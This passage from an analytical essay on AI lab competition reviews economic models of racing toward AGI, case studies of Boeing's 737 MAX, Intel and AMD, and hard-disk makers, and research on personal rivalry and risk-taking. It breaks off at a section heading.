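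Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits. If the winner donates half its profits to causes that every team values as highly as winning, effective enmity falls by half. When teams know all capabilities and enmity starts at 0.5, this reduction moves a leader with a lead of 0.25 from half safety to full safety.

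### A fixed pool of resources

Armstrong's teams have no budgets, so adding a team doesn't reduce the others' resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which its firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe once someone builds it.

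Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can expect to benefit from building AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of building AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so each firm may as well try to win.

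Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, more resources can improve safety when there are few firms because each then has enough for safety work as well as speed. A limit on computing power might therefore make a small industry more dangerous. For consolidation to have its full benefit, the number of firms and the resources of each need to change together.

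### Two labs that would both prefer to wait

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out how labs can race towards a prize with negative expected value. Two players are about to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability p. If it goes wrong, each player loses D. If it goes well, the second player gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

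first to deploy: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

second: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D.

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − p) × D, is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers to go first or second. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S) × p), however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment is worth doing for its own sake only if V is above (I + (1 − p) × D)/((1 − S) × p).

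For example, suppose deploying AGI costs the first player 10 and is safe half the time. If it is safe, the first player gets the value of AGI and the second gets nothing, but if it fails, each player loses 100. Going first beats going second once AGI is worth more than 20, but the first player's expected payoff is positive only above 120. At a value of 60, the first player expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 50, so each tries to be first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If each player lost 1,000 instead of 100 in a failure, the lower threshold would stay at 20 and the upper one would rise to 1,020.

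Distrust makes this worse. In the original example, suppose each player believes that its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, although they cannot both be right. To each player, going first seems to cut the risk by 10 percentage points, a benefit worth 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment. Each would therefore deploy at any positive value of AGI, and a greater fear of catastrophe would make each more eager to go first.

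Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy at once with the same risk. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, the risk of catastrophe would no longer cancel out when a player compares deploying with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, for instance, a high enough risk rules out a permanent race. The assumption that another lab will deploy anyway becomes more plausible as the number of labs grows. Tan's argument therefore explains why two labs might race, but gives no reason to expect two labs to race harder than ten would.

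The same limit applies to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), which compares two competing firms with the same two firms maximising their joint profit. Each firm can deploy an AI system now, or test it first and deploy later if the tests find nothing wrong. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market if both systems turn out to be safe.

Suppose two firms each have a system with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. With the whole market, a safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5. Deploying immediately therefore has an expected first-period payoff of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If testing is perfect, the firms would jointly choose to wait. But a firm that deploys alone gains market share in the second period if both systems are safe, which happens 64 per cent of the time if the risks are independent. If going first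 secures three quarters of the market instead of half, the expected gain is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, which outweighs the loss. If it secures only 60 per cent, the gain is about 0.06, so neither firm would deploy alone. But if one did, the other would do better to deploy too. This would cost it only 0.05, because the two would split the first-period market, and would protect about 0.06 of later earnings. Both firms may therefore wait, or both may deploy early for fear of losing market share. Premature deployment also becomes more likely when the systems have similar flaws, because there is then a greater chance that both are safe.

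Choi and colleagues find that competition can also delay deployment. When testing is poor and the two systems have similar flaws, each firm may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. As the risk increases, the typical problem changes from rushed deployment to too little deployment. Beyond a certain point, no firm deploys early, whether the firms compete or coordinate. Two labs therefore do not always deploy sooner than one combined lab would.

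### Why more players can be more careful

In 2025, a year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn published a model in which two players are the worst case. Each player chooses how powerful to make a technology, and a catastrophe follows if anyone exceeds a limit that nobody knows in advance. One of his examples is the fear among Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a player with more powerful technology has a better chance of winning it.

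Unlike in Armstrong's model, any player can cause the disaster, not just the winner. A player that loosens its precautions puts its own survival at risk even if it has little chance of winning. As more players join, the risk to a player from its own recklessness therefore hardly falls, while the benefit falls in proportion to (N − 1)/N², the expression for each contestant's effort in the simplest contest.

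For this result, Polborn assumes that no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. If the most eager player values the prize at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, his formula gives these probabilities of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium.

| Effect of relative power on who wins | Two players | Three players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (exponent of 3) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
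| Very strong (exponent of 30) | 42% | 39% | 21% |

These are best cases, because there is also an equilibrium in which every player drops all restraint. Once the others have done so, a player who stayed careful would lose the contest without reducing the danger.

The table's figures also hold only if new players are no more eager to win than the existing ones. In this model, everyone ends up as reckless as the most eager player. Suppose a field grows from three players to ten, and one of the newcomers values the prize at three tenths of the loss rather than one tenth. With the moderate exponent, the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.1 to 7.3 per cent instead of falling to 2.6 per cent. Bostrom's worry that a large pool will contain at least one careless developer therefore applies here too, and the added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of extra players.

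### The price of a month's delay

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to improve the world's safety for a lab to accept it. In his model, each lab devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how much of the rest to use for capabilities research. Slower progress leaves more time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future earnings.

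He calls the smallest risk reduction that a lab would accept for a month's delay its hurdle. With N identical labs,

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The formula has three parts, because Nr combines two of them:

- The discount rate, r, is what any developer loses by earning its money a month later, even without rivals.
- The hazard externality, (N − 1)r, arises because a lab's own work creates only 1/N of the industry's danger. It therefore weighs its gain from speed against only a fraction of the total risk.
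- The contest part, κ(N − 1)π, comes from the prize for leading the market. The letter κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs hope to earn.

A lab that finishes a month earlier gains r from earlier earnings and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Since it counts only 1/N of the industry's hazard, that hazard must rise by N times the total gain before the lab would prefer to wait. This required rise is the hurdle in the formula.

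Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month and κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps, win or lose. With three labs, π is one half, and the hurdle is 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. These percentages measure accumulated hazard, and a total of 100 per cent corresponds to a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all the labs, the hurdle would be only the first term, 0.25 per cent a month.

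The next table shows the results for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing used for capability research | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
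| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The row for three labs therefore repeats his assumptions, and only the other rows are results. The rows for four and five labs are unrealistic because those labs stop serving customers altogether, which they can do because the model leaves out revenue from services.

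The results depend heavily on the assumed starting risk. If Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe among three racing labs instead of 75 per cent, the labs' hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### A variant in which pressure peaks at three labs

In the main version, adding a lab reduces each lab's share of the hazard, so the industry's total hazard stays the same if every lab works at the same pace as before. Gan also tries assuming instead that each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hazard externality then no longer grows with the number of labs, N, and the contest part is proportional to (1 − 1/N) × 3/(3 + N).

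| Labs | Contest term | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.300 | 7.5% |
| Three | 0.333 | 8.3% |
| Four | 0.321 | 8.0% |
| Five | 0.300 | 7.5% |
| Ten | 0.208 | 5.4% |

The pressure on each lab is greatest with three labs and considerably lower with ten. This is the closest any of these models comes to supporting the counterargument. But total risk still rises with every lab added, at least up to five, the largest number for which Gan calculates it. Each lab may be under less pressure, but there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

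The peak at three also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were 15 times the value of each lab's business instead of three times, pressure would peak at five labs. If the labs had no business apart from the prize, pressure would keep rising with every lab added. That last result is the reverse of the simplest contest, where contestants for a winner-take-all prize try hardest when there are only two of them. The results differ because a lab in Gan's model spends nothing extra to go faster and only risks its own future earnings. A lab with many rivals and no secure business has only a small chance of winning, so it risks little by going faster.

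### One careful lab, or no secrets

Gan also calculates what happens if one of three labs slows down alone. If that lab cuts its research share from 50 to 0.06 per cent, the level that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the lab instead cuts its share to 10 per cent, the probability falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three labs made that cut.

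The number of labs affects whether rivals follow when one lab slows down slightly. They also slow down if the prize, divided by the value of each lab's business, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. If it is smaller, they speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs it is 3, the ratio that Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown leaves the rivals' pace unchanged. With ten labs it is 80, so the rivals would nearly always speed up. Of the results from these models, this one best supports the common view, because it doesn't depend on an agreement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm's credible promise to be more careful leads its rivals to slow down.

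In Gan's model, publishing research would have a larger effect than one lab's restraint. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs equally, which removes the hazard externality. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

In Gan's model, labs that publish all their research are as close as possible, but they don't race because none can pull ahead. Closeness creates pressure to race only when an advance can put one lab in front. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some research private, which would bring back some of the racing. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

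### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models differ in whether a new lab adds resources or takes them from the others. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own chips. If ten labs had to share the chips of three, each would have only 30 per cent as many. Even if they used 95 per cent of their computing for capability research, Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the period would last about 21 months, compared with 18 months for three labs. The probability of catastrophe would be between 66 and 75 per cent, so the larger field would be slightly safer. Dividing a fixed pool has the opposite effect in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where the speed of separate firms adds up across the industry, whereas each of Gan's labs has to reach the goal on its own.

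A fixed pool seems the better assumption for a merger, or for a period when chip factories cannot expand output quickly. A new lab with wealthy backers is closer to Gan's case, since its money may pay for data centres that nobody would otherwise have built. Evidence about one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to the other. Closing a lab might not slow the industry much if its rivals bought the chips.

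The models also differ in who can cause a disaster and what a lab would lose in one. In Armstrong's model, a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and an extra team makes winning less likely. In Polborn's, any lab can cause a disaster, and each lab would lose as much in a large field as in a small one. Going from three players to ten raises the risk from 53 to 82 per cent in Armstrong's model when µ is 1 and everyone knows all capabilities, but lowers it from 6.1 to 2.6 per cent in Polborn's. Polborn's assumption suits accidents that could happen at any lab during development, if the people in charge fear for their lives as well as their companies. Armstrong's suits a danger that arises only when someone completes the first very powerful system.

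The decisiveness of a lead can matter more than either assumption. In Gan's model, if κ is halved, so that a head start counts for half as much, three labs take 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent. That is slightly safer than removing one lab and leaving κ unchanged, which gives 53 per cent. In Polborn's table, ten players in a contest where power is very decisive face a risk of 21 per cent, three times that of two players in the more moderate contest. Tan's two players would also stop racing at a loss if the runner-up kept enough of the prize, about 45 per cent in the example above. On this evidence, letting the runner-up keep more of the market would be a more reliable approach than trying to change the number of labs, because it reduces the pressure to race in all of these models.

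## What has two-firm rivalry done in other industries?

A few other industries have had only two or three serious competitors for years, and researchers and investigators have studied some of them closely. Aircraft, computer processors and hard disk drives are useful to compare because the evidence from them supports different conclusions about rivalry.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines, and promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Its American rival Boeing sold the competing 737, which dated from the 1960s, and had been considering a completely new replacement since 2005. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought a new aircraft might arrive towards the end of the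 decade.

American Airlines changed that plan, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The airline had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive phoned his counterpart at Boeing to say American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched that aircraft, the 737 MAX, in August, with commitments for 496 from five airlines. An industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

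After a rival threatened its sales, Boeing moved faster than it had planned, which is racing in the sense used for AI labs. But it saved time by innovating less, so someone counting patents or new designs might well have taken the MAX as a sign of weak competition.

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which could cause a stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the pilots lost control. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes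 killed 346 people.

The committee found signs of schedule and cost pressure throughout the programme. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money. The next year, managers rejected an engineer's request for a second, computed measure of airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have required pilots to train in a simulator. Avoiding simulator training was one of the programme's main aims, since it made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt.

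That aim also affected certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

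### What else went wrong with the 737 MAX

In its report on the 737 MAX accidents, the House committee listed pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo first among five themes. It found several cases in which efforts to save money and keep to schedule had endangered the public. It also blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and concealment of information, and the FAA's weak oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

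Several of these other faults had little to do with Airbus. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines. The FAA had also delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey of those employees, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure". A Florida repair firm had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The crew who flew it the day before the crash had regained control by cutting power to the system that MCAS was controlling, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

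Some current and former employees thought Boeing had begun to put finance ahead of engineering after its merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, long before the A320neo. Although Boeing was short of time, it had enough money to spend $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, more than four times the estimated cost of a new aircraft. The FAA and Boeing had also made similar mistakes with an earlier aircraft, the 787. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires, and investigators again found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate oversight.

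There is strong evidence that Airbus changed which aircraft Boeing built, because Boeing reversed a stated plan within months. Competition's role in the crashes is less certain. Boeing later planned to make MCAS use both sensors, a repair that did not require a new aircraft. Even a hurried 737 MAX might therefore have been safe if Boeing had listened to its engineers or the FAA had asked more questions, two safeguards that competition made more important.

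### Intel without AMD

We cannot observe what Boeing would have decided without Airbus, but Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, made a similar comparison for computer processors by simulating the industry with and without AMD, Intel's smaller rival. The two firms sold about 95 per cent of the processors in personal computers. The study used standard speed tests to measure chip quality, so it did not have to rely on patents as a substitute.

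In the model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter. A larger research budget raises the chance that the firm's best chip will move up a step in quality. A firm that is behind can advance more easily because it learns from the leader. Consumers compare the chips on sale with the one they already own and the ones they expect soon, then decide whether to buy or wait.

Goettler and Gordon looked for values of consumers' preferences and firms' research efficiency that made the simulated industry match the real one from 1993 to 2004 on measures including average prices, market shares and rates of innovation. They then kept those values, removed AMD and calculated what Intel would do as a monopolist.

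In a simulation of the chip market without AMD, the best chip improved 4.2 per cent faster than in a simulation with AMD. Intel alone spent about $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice as much as the two firms spent together in the simulation with AMD. Consumers were still worse off by about $12 billion a year without AMD, because prices were 50 per cent higher.

In a simulated contest between two identical Intels, the best chip improved about 16 per cent more slowly than with Intel and the weaker AMD, so the evenly matched rivals did not push each other hardest. The two equal firms competed so fiercely on price that they earned less from research. When Goettler and Gordon varied the share of customers AMD could reach, innovation was highest with AMD shut out of half the market.

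These results differ from the 2005 model behind the inverted-U, in which tougher price competition always makes evenly matched firms innovate more. Goettler and Gordon attribute the difference partly to leaders that keep investing and partly to durable goods.

### Why old chips compete with new ones

A processor lasts for years, so a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold. In 2004, 82 per cent of computer purchases were replacements, and owners upgraded about every 3.3 years. If Intel had stopped improving its chips, many owners would have kept the ones they had. A monopolist can also charge more for an upgrade than a firm with a close rival, so it earns more from each improvement.

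The result reverses if enough first-time buyers enter the market, because a monopolist can sell to them without improving its product. Two firms also innovate faster than one if buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price. If chips wear out faster, however, innovation falls more with two firms than with one, because customers who will soon need another chip gain less from choosing the better one.

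The AI market probably resembles the cases in which two firms innovate faster than one. Most customers pay for use, so a lab does not have to persuade them to replace something they own. New customers are arriving quickly, and some pay far more for a better model. The 4.2 per cent estimate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an AI lab lost its only rival.

Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology, which helped to keep either from getting far ahead. In a simulation where two identical Intels can't learn from each other, they first compete fiercely for the lead. Eventually one falls so far behind that it stops innovating, and the other then slows down too. Over 75 simulated years, innovation is 13 per cent lower than with the estimated amount of learning. But if learning is 40 per cent as strong as estimated, two firms innovate about 11 per cent faster than a monopolist.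 AI labs that found ways to stop rivals copying them might therefore race harder at first, then much less once one of them gave up.

### Hard disks, from a dozen makers to three

The hard disk industry shrank from about a dozen manufacturers to three in 20 years, mostly through mergers. It therefore covers much of the range between ten rivals and three, which the studies of Boeing and Intel don't address. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, estimated how firms' incentives changed as the number of firms fell.

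In Igami and Uetake's model, at most one firm acts in each period. It can close, improve its production, offer to buy a rival or do nothing. They estimated the profits from each choice using prices, sales and market shares, and inferred the costs from what firms did. If firms often merged for small gains in profit, for example, merging must have been fairly cheap. They could then calculate how likely a firm was to innovate with different numbers of competitors.

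In an earlier draft of the paper, Igami and Uetake (2016) found that a firm's incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of firms went from one to three, then levelled off. The rise occurred in every year and at every level of productivity. They explain it by pre-emption, meaning that a firm improves its production before a rival can. A monopolist has less reason to hurry because it has fewer rivals to pre-empt.

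Beyond three firms, the effect of another rival on innovation depended on the firm and the year. The most productive firms kept innovating more with each new rival, but by less each time. Firms in the middle hardly changed, and the least productive often innovated less. The effect was also more positive in the industry's early years, when firms had more future profits to compete for.

The evidence from disk makers bears more directly on effort per firm than the other two cases do, and it offers little support for the counterargument. If AI labs behaved like disk makers, a fall from ten labs to three would not make the strongest ones race harder, and might make them race slightly less. Under the same assumption, a fall from three to two would reduce each lab's effort. In the simplest contest model, by contrast, each contestant tries hardest when there are two.

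The study also simulated merger policies. In slides on a later version, Igami and Uetake (2019) reported a total of about 45 innovations when regulators allowed every merger, 49 when they blocked mergers once three firms remained, and 50 when they blocked them once six remained. The leading firm's technology differed by only about 1 per cent between allowing every merger and blocking them at six firms, so most of the extra innovation seems to have come from other firms catching up with the leader.

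These figures don't capture any effect that mergers may have had on the pace of technological progress across the whole industry. Igami and Uetake count an innovation when a firm improves its own productivity relative to the industry's general technological trend, and they take that trend, in which disks' storage density doubled about every 12 months, as given. A similar study of AI would measure how quickly labs adopt better training methods while assuming that the methods themselves arrive on a fixed schedule.

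A lone disk maker has little reason to innovate while a lone Intel has plenty, even though hard disks also last for years. Igami and Uetake point out that people replaced their computers because of new processors and operating systems, not new disks. A disk monopolist could therefore count on replacement sales without making much better disks.

### How these industries differ from AI

| | Aircraft | Processors | Hard disks | Frontier AI |
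|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's failure harm its rivals? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, if it causes a catastrophe |
| Does a regulator approve each product for safety? | Yes | No | No | Not in the United States |
| Can a lead become permanent? | It can last for years | Yes, if the follower cannot copy | Only with constant investment | Possibly, if AI automates research |

Boeing suffered heavily from its own failure. The crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion by January 2020, and regulators had kept the MAX grounded for 18 months by the time the House committee reported. Meanwhile, Airbus could keep selling the A320neo. An AI lab also has commercial reasons to avoid ordinary failures, but a catastrophe could hurt its rivals as badly as the lab itself. In Tan's model, this shared harm gives neither lab a reason to let the other go first. But it does give labs a stronger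 reason than chip makers have to help with each other's safety work.

The Boeing case is more worrying for AI because the FAA had to certify the MAX before Boeing could sell it, and the dangerous design still passed. A lab in the United States can release a model without a comparable certificate, and labs do much of their own safety testing, as Boeing's employees did. Processors and disks don't need such approval either, but their failures are rarely deadly.

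An airline keeps its aircraft for many years, so Boeing could lose a customer for a long time when an order went to Airbus. AI customers can change models within months, so one late release does a lab less harm. AI is at present closer to the disk industry, where firms had to invest constantly because their equipment became obsolete within a few quarters. But if a lab's models could improve themselves fast enough, the processor simulation without copying would be the better comparison.

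### How much three cases can prove

These three industries were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they are evidence against claims about what rivalry always does but can't show what it usually does. Boeing's reversal is good evidence that having only two large competitors does not guarantee restraint. The processor study makes it hard to argue that a close rival always speeds up innovation, and the disk study makes it hard to argue that each firm always tries hardest when there are two. Both studies' conclusions rest on simulated industries, so they are only as reliable as the models.

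Only the aircraft case provides much evidence about safety, and it includes no comparison with a market of more than two firms. Boeing might have hurried just as much, or more, if four other manufacturers had launched more efficient aircraft. A better test would need many industries in which the number of firms changed for reasons unrelated to innovation, with records of accidents and testing as well as new products.

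## Do personal rivalries make lab leaders take more risks?

The studies of aircraft, processors and disks treat each firm as a single decision-maker that cares about profit. But the people who run a firm may also care about which competitor beats them. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used to work under him there. If that history makes either man more willing to take risks, their labs could race harder than two similar labs whose leaders had never met.

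### What turns a competitor into a rival

Economists often use "rivalry" to mean competition. *The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship that makes a contest matter more to someone than the objective stakes would justify. For example, a salesperson may care more about beating one colleague than another to the same bonus. Rivalry can be weak or strong, and it need not be mutual.

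Rivalry tends to grow between competitors who are similar, meet often and have close contests. Frontier labs fit this description well because they sell similar products, release new models every few months and keep overtaking one another. Among sports teams, the best single predictor of rivalry is how near they are to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters about two miles apart in San Francisco, according to *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, a March 2026 New York Times report in DT Next.

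Personal rivalry is different from a close race. Two labs can be closely matched even if their leaders have no shared history, and former colleagues can stay rivals long after one's lab has fallen behind.

To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018), in *Going for It on Fourth Down*, suggest that rivalries are more likely to develop when competitors are fewer and more equal, but they did not test this. The 2010 paper mentions an auction study in which bidders were more likely to exceed their own limits against a few other bidders than against many. The researchers who ran that study suspected that rivalry was the reason, but a bidder with few opponents may also think that one more bid will win.

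### Effort against known rivals

In the 2014 paper *Driven to Win*, Gavin Kilduff studied long-distance runners, who often race against the same people. He used race records and, according to NYU Stern, the business school where he works, surveyed a few hundred volunteers. People reported being more motivated against their rivals, and runners ran faster in races their rivals had also entered. But runners choose their races, and some may save their best form for the ones where they expect to meet a rival.

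A later study, *When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2026), avoids this problem. It examined TopCoder's programming contests, which also provided evidence on the number of competitors. TopCoder assigns contestants to rooms at random, so whether they meet a rival is a matter of chance. The researchers scored the rivalry between each pair by how often the two had met in the past year, how often they had finished almost level and how long they had been close in the rankings.

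A moderately large increase in rivalry (one standard deviation) raised a contestant's score by about 4.3 points, or 2 per cent of the average. An equivalent increase in the number of closely ranked opponents raised it by only 1.2 points, so a shared history seems to affect people separately from how evenly matched they are now. Both effects are small, but the rivalries were mild and the people had met only a few times.

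Rivalry raised skilled contestants' scores by about 5.5 points and lowered less skilled contestants' scores by about 1.6. It also hurt people who were about to drop to a lower status level on the site, with an estimated loss of 4 to 5 points for those of average skill. If leaders of AI labs respond the same way, a feud might improve a lab's work while the lab is rising in rank and harm it when the lab is about to lose its position.

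### Cheating and gambling

More effort would speed up a race without necessarily making it more dangerous. Evidence on cheating and risk-taking is more relevant to safety, and several studies have compared how people behave against rivals and against other opponents.

| Setting | Measure | Other opponents | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian football | Yellow cards per match | 4.25 | 6.03 |
| Students advising a stranger | Share who lied | 12% | 50% |
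| Online negotiation | Share who deceived | 33% | 56% |
| American football | Tries for two points after a touchdown | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| American football | Gambles on fourth down | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Card game | Cards turned over per round | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The first three rows come from *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016). The researchers counted yellow cards, which referees give for dangerous or dishonest play, in 2,788 matches in Italy's top league. They treated teams from the same city as rivals. Matches between rivals had about 40 per cent more yellow cards, and the difference remained after they adjusted for how close the teams were in the league table. Referees may also be stricter in these matches, although the researchers think referees' training makes this unlikely.

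In the second study, students at Ohio State University could earn 80 cents instead of 40 by lying to a student from another university, who was actually a computer simulation. Half of the 24 people who thought they were dealing with the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, lied, compared with 5 of the 41 paired with Berkeley or Virginia, though the groups were small. How much the students disliked the other university did not predict whether they lied, so rivalry seems to be more than dislike.

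In the negotiation study, people played a car dealer selling equipment to another dealer. Some read that the two had been evenly matched competitors for 20 years, and others read that the buyer had only recently opened. Those who read about the long rivalry deceived the buyer more often about the offers they already had. But they were hardly more likely to state a false figure. Most of the difference came from vaguer claims, such as calling a poor offer "very strong".

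The remaining rows come from To and colleagues, who analysed 2,048 games in America's National Football League. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which succeeds 98.6 per cent of the time, or try for two points, which succeeds 45.7 per cent of the time. The kick yields slightly more on average, 0.99 points against 0.91, so trying for two is mostly a way to take a risk. A team can also take a risk on fourth down, its last attempt to gain the required distance, by trying to keep the ball instead of kicking it.

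Teams gambled more against rivals in both situations. Professional coaches make these decisions with a lot at stake, so their choices are a better guide to chief executives' behavior than students' choices are. But the increase on fourth down was less than one percentage point, and neither result was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between teams and years.

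To and his co-authors then ran an experiment with 137 students at the University of Arizona, all of whom had said they felt a strong rivalry with Arizona State University. Each student played cards against someone wearing a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado. A round had 32 cards. Thirty were supposed to add 10 points each, and the other two were supposed to wipe out the round's score. Players could stop whenever they liked.

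With a fair deck, stopping after 10 or 11 cards would give the highest average score, about 47 points. Stopping after 17 would average 36 points, and stopping after 20 would average 27. Both groups therefore went well past the best stopping point, and players facing a rival went further. The researchers had arranged the deck so that the bad cards came late in most rounds, which may have encouraged both groups to keep going. Players could also win a dollar by beating their opponent, which might justify some extra risk, but both groups were offered the same dollar.

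Players' heart rates rose from about 80 to 88 beats a minute against a rival, and from 81 to 84 against a non-rival. Players facing a rival also said they were more focused on what they could gain. In the researchers' analysis, both changes partly explained why players took more risks against a rival. A fast pulse matters less when a company decides over several weeks, but a focus on gains could last that long.

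Competition without rivalry may not increase risk-taking. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson used the same kind of card game with 115 people to compare competition with no competition. On average, competing did not change how much risk people took. Some responded to competition as a challenge and others as a threat, and these responses had opposite effects on risk-taking.

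### Pressure from behind

Racing drivers provide evidence about a different kind of pressure, the fear of losing a position. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied crashes in NASCAR's top stock-car series from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when others just below them in the rankings threatened to overtake them. Pressure from below had a stronger effect than pressure from just above, and its effect was strongest when the rankings changed little from one race to the next.

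These drivers were close in rank, but the analysis did not depend on any personal history between them. The result therefore supports the claim that being close in rank leads to risk-taking, but it does not show that feuds do. The last part of the result also suggests that the effect is weaker for AI, where the order of the top labs has been very unstable.

Formula One shows a similar pattern. The organisational researcher Henrich Greve describes a 2018 study in which drivers of similar status collided especially often if they were also similar in age, or if they were near the top of the rankings late in the season, when there was most to win.

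A smaller field does not necessarily lead to more gambling. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the first rounds of the most competitive version, fewer than a tenth of players followed that strategy. People took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants. If strangers gamble less in small groups, a small field would be more reckless only if personal rivalry were strong enough to outweigh that effect.

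### Two players in an AI race

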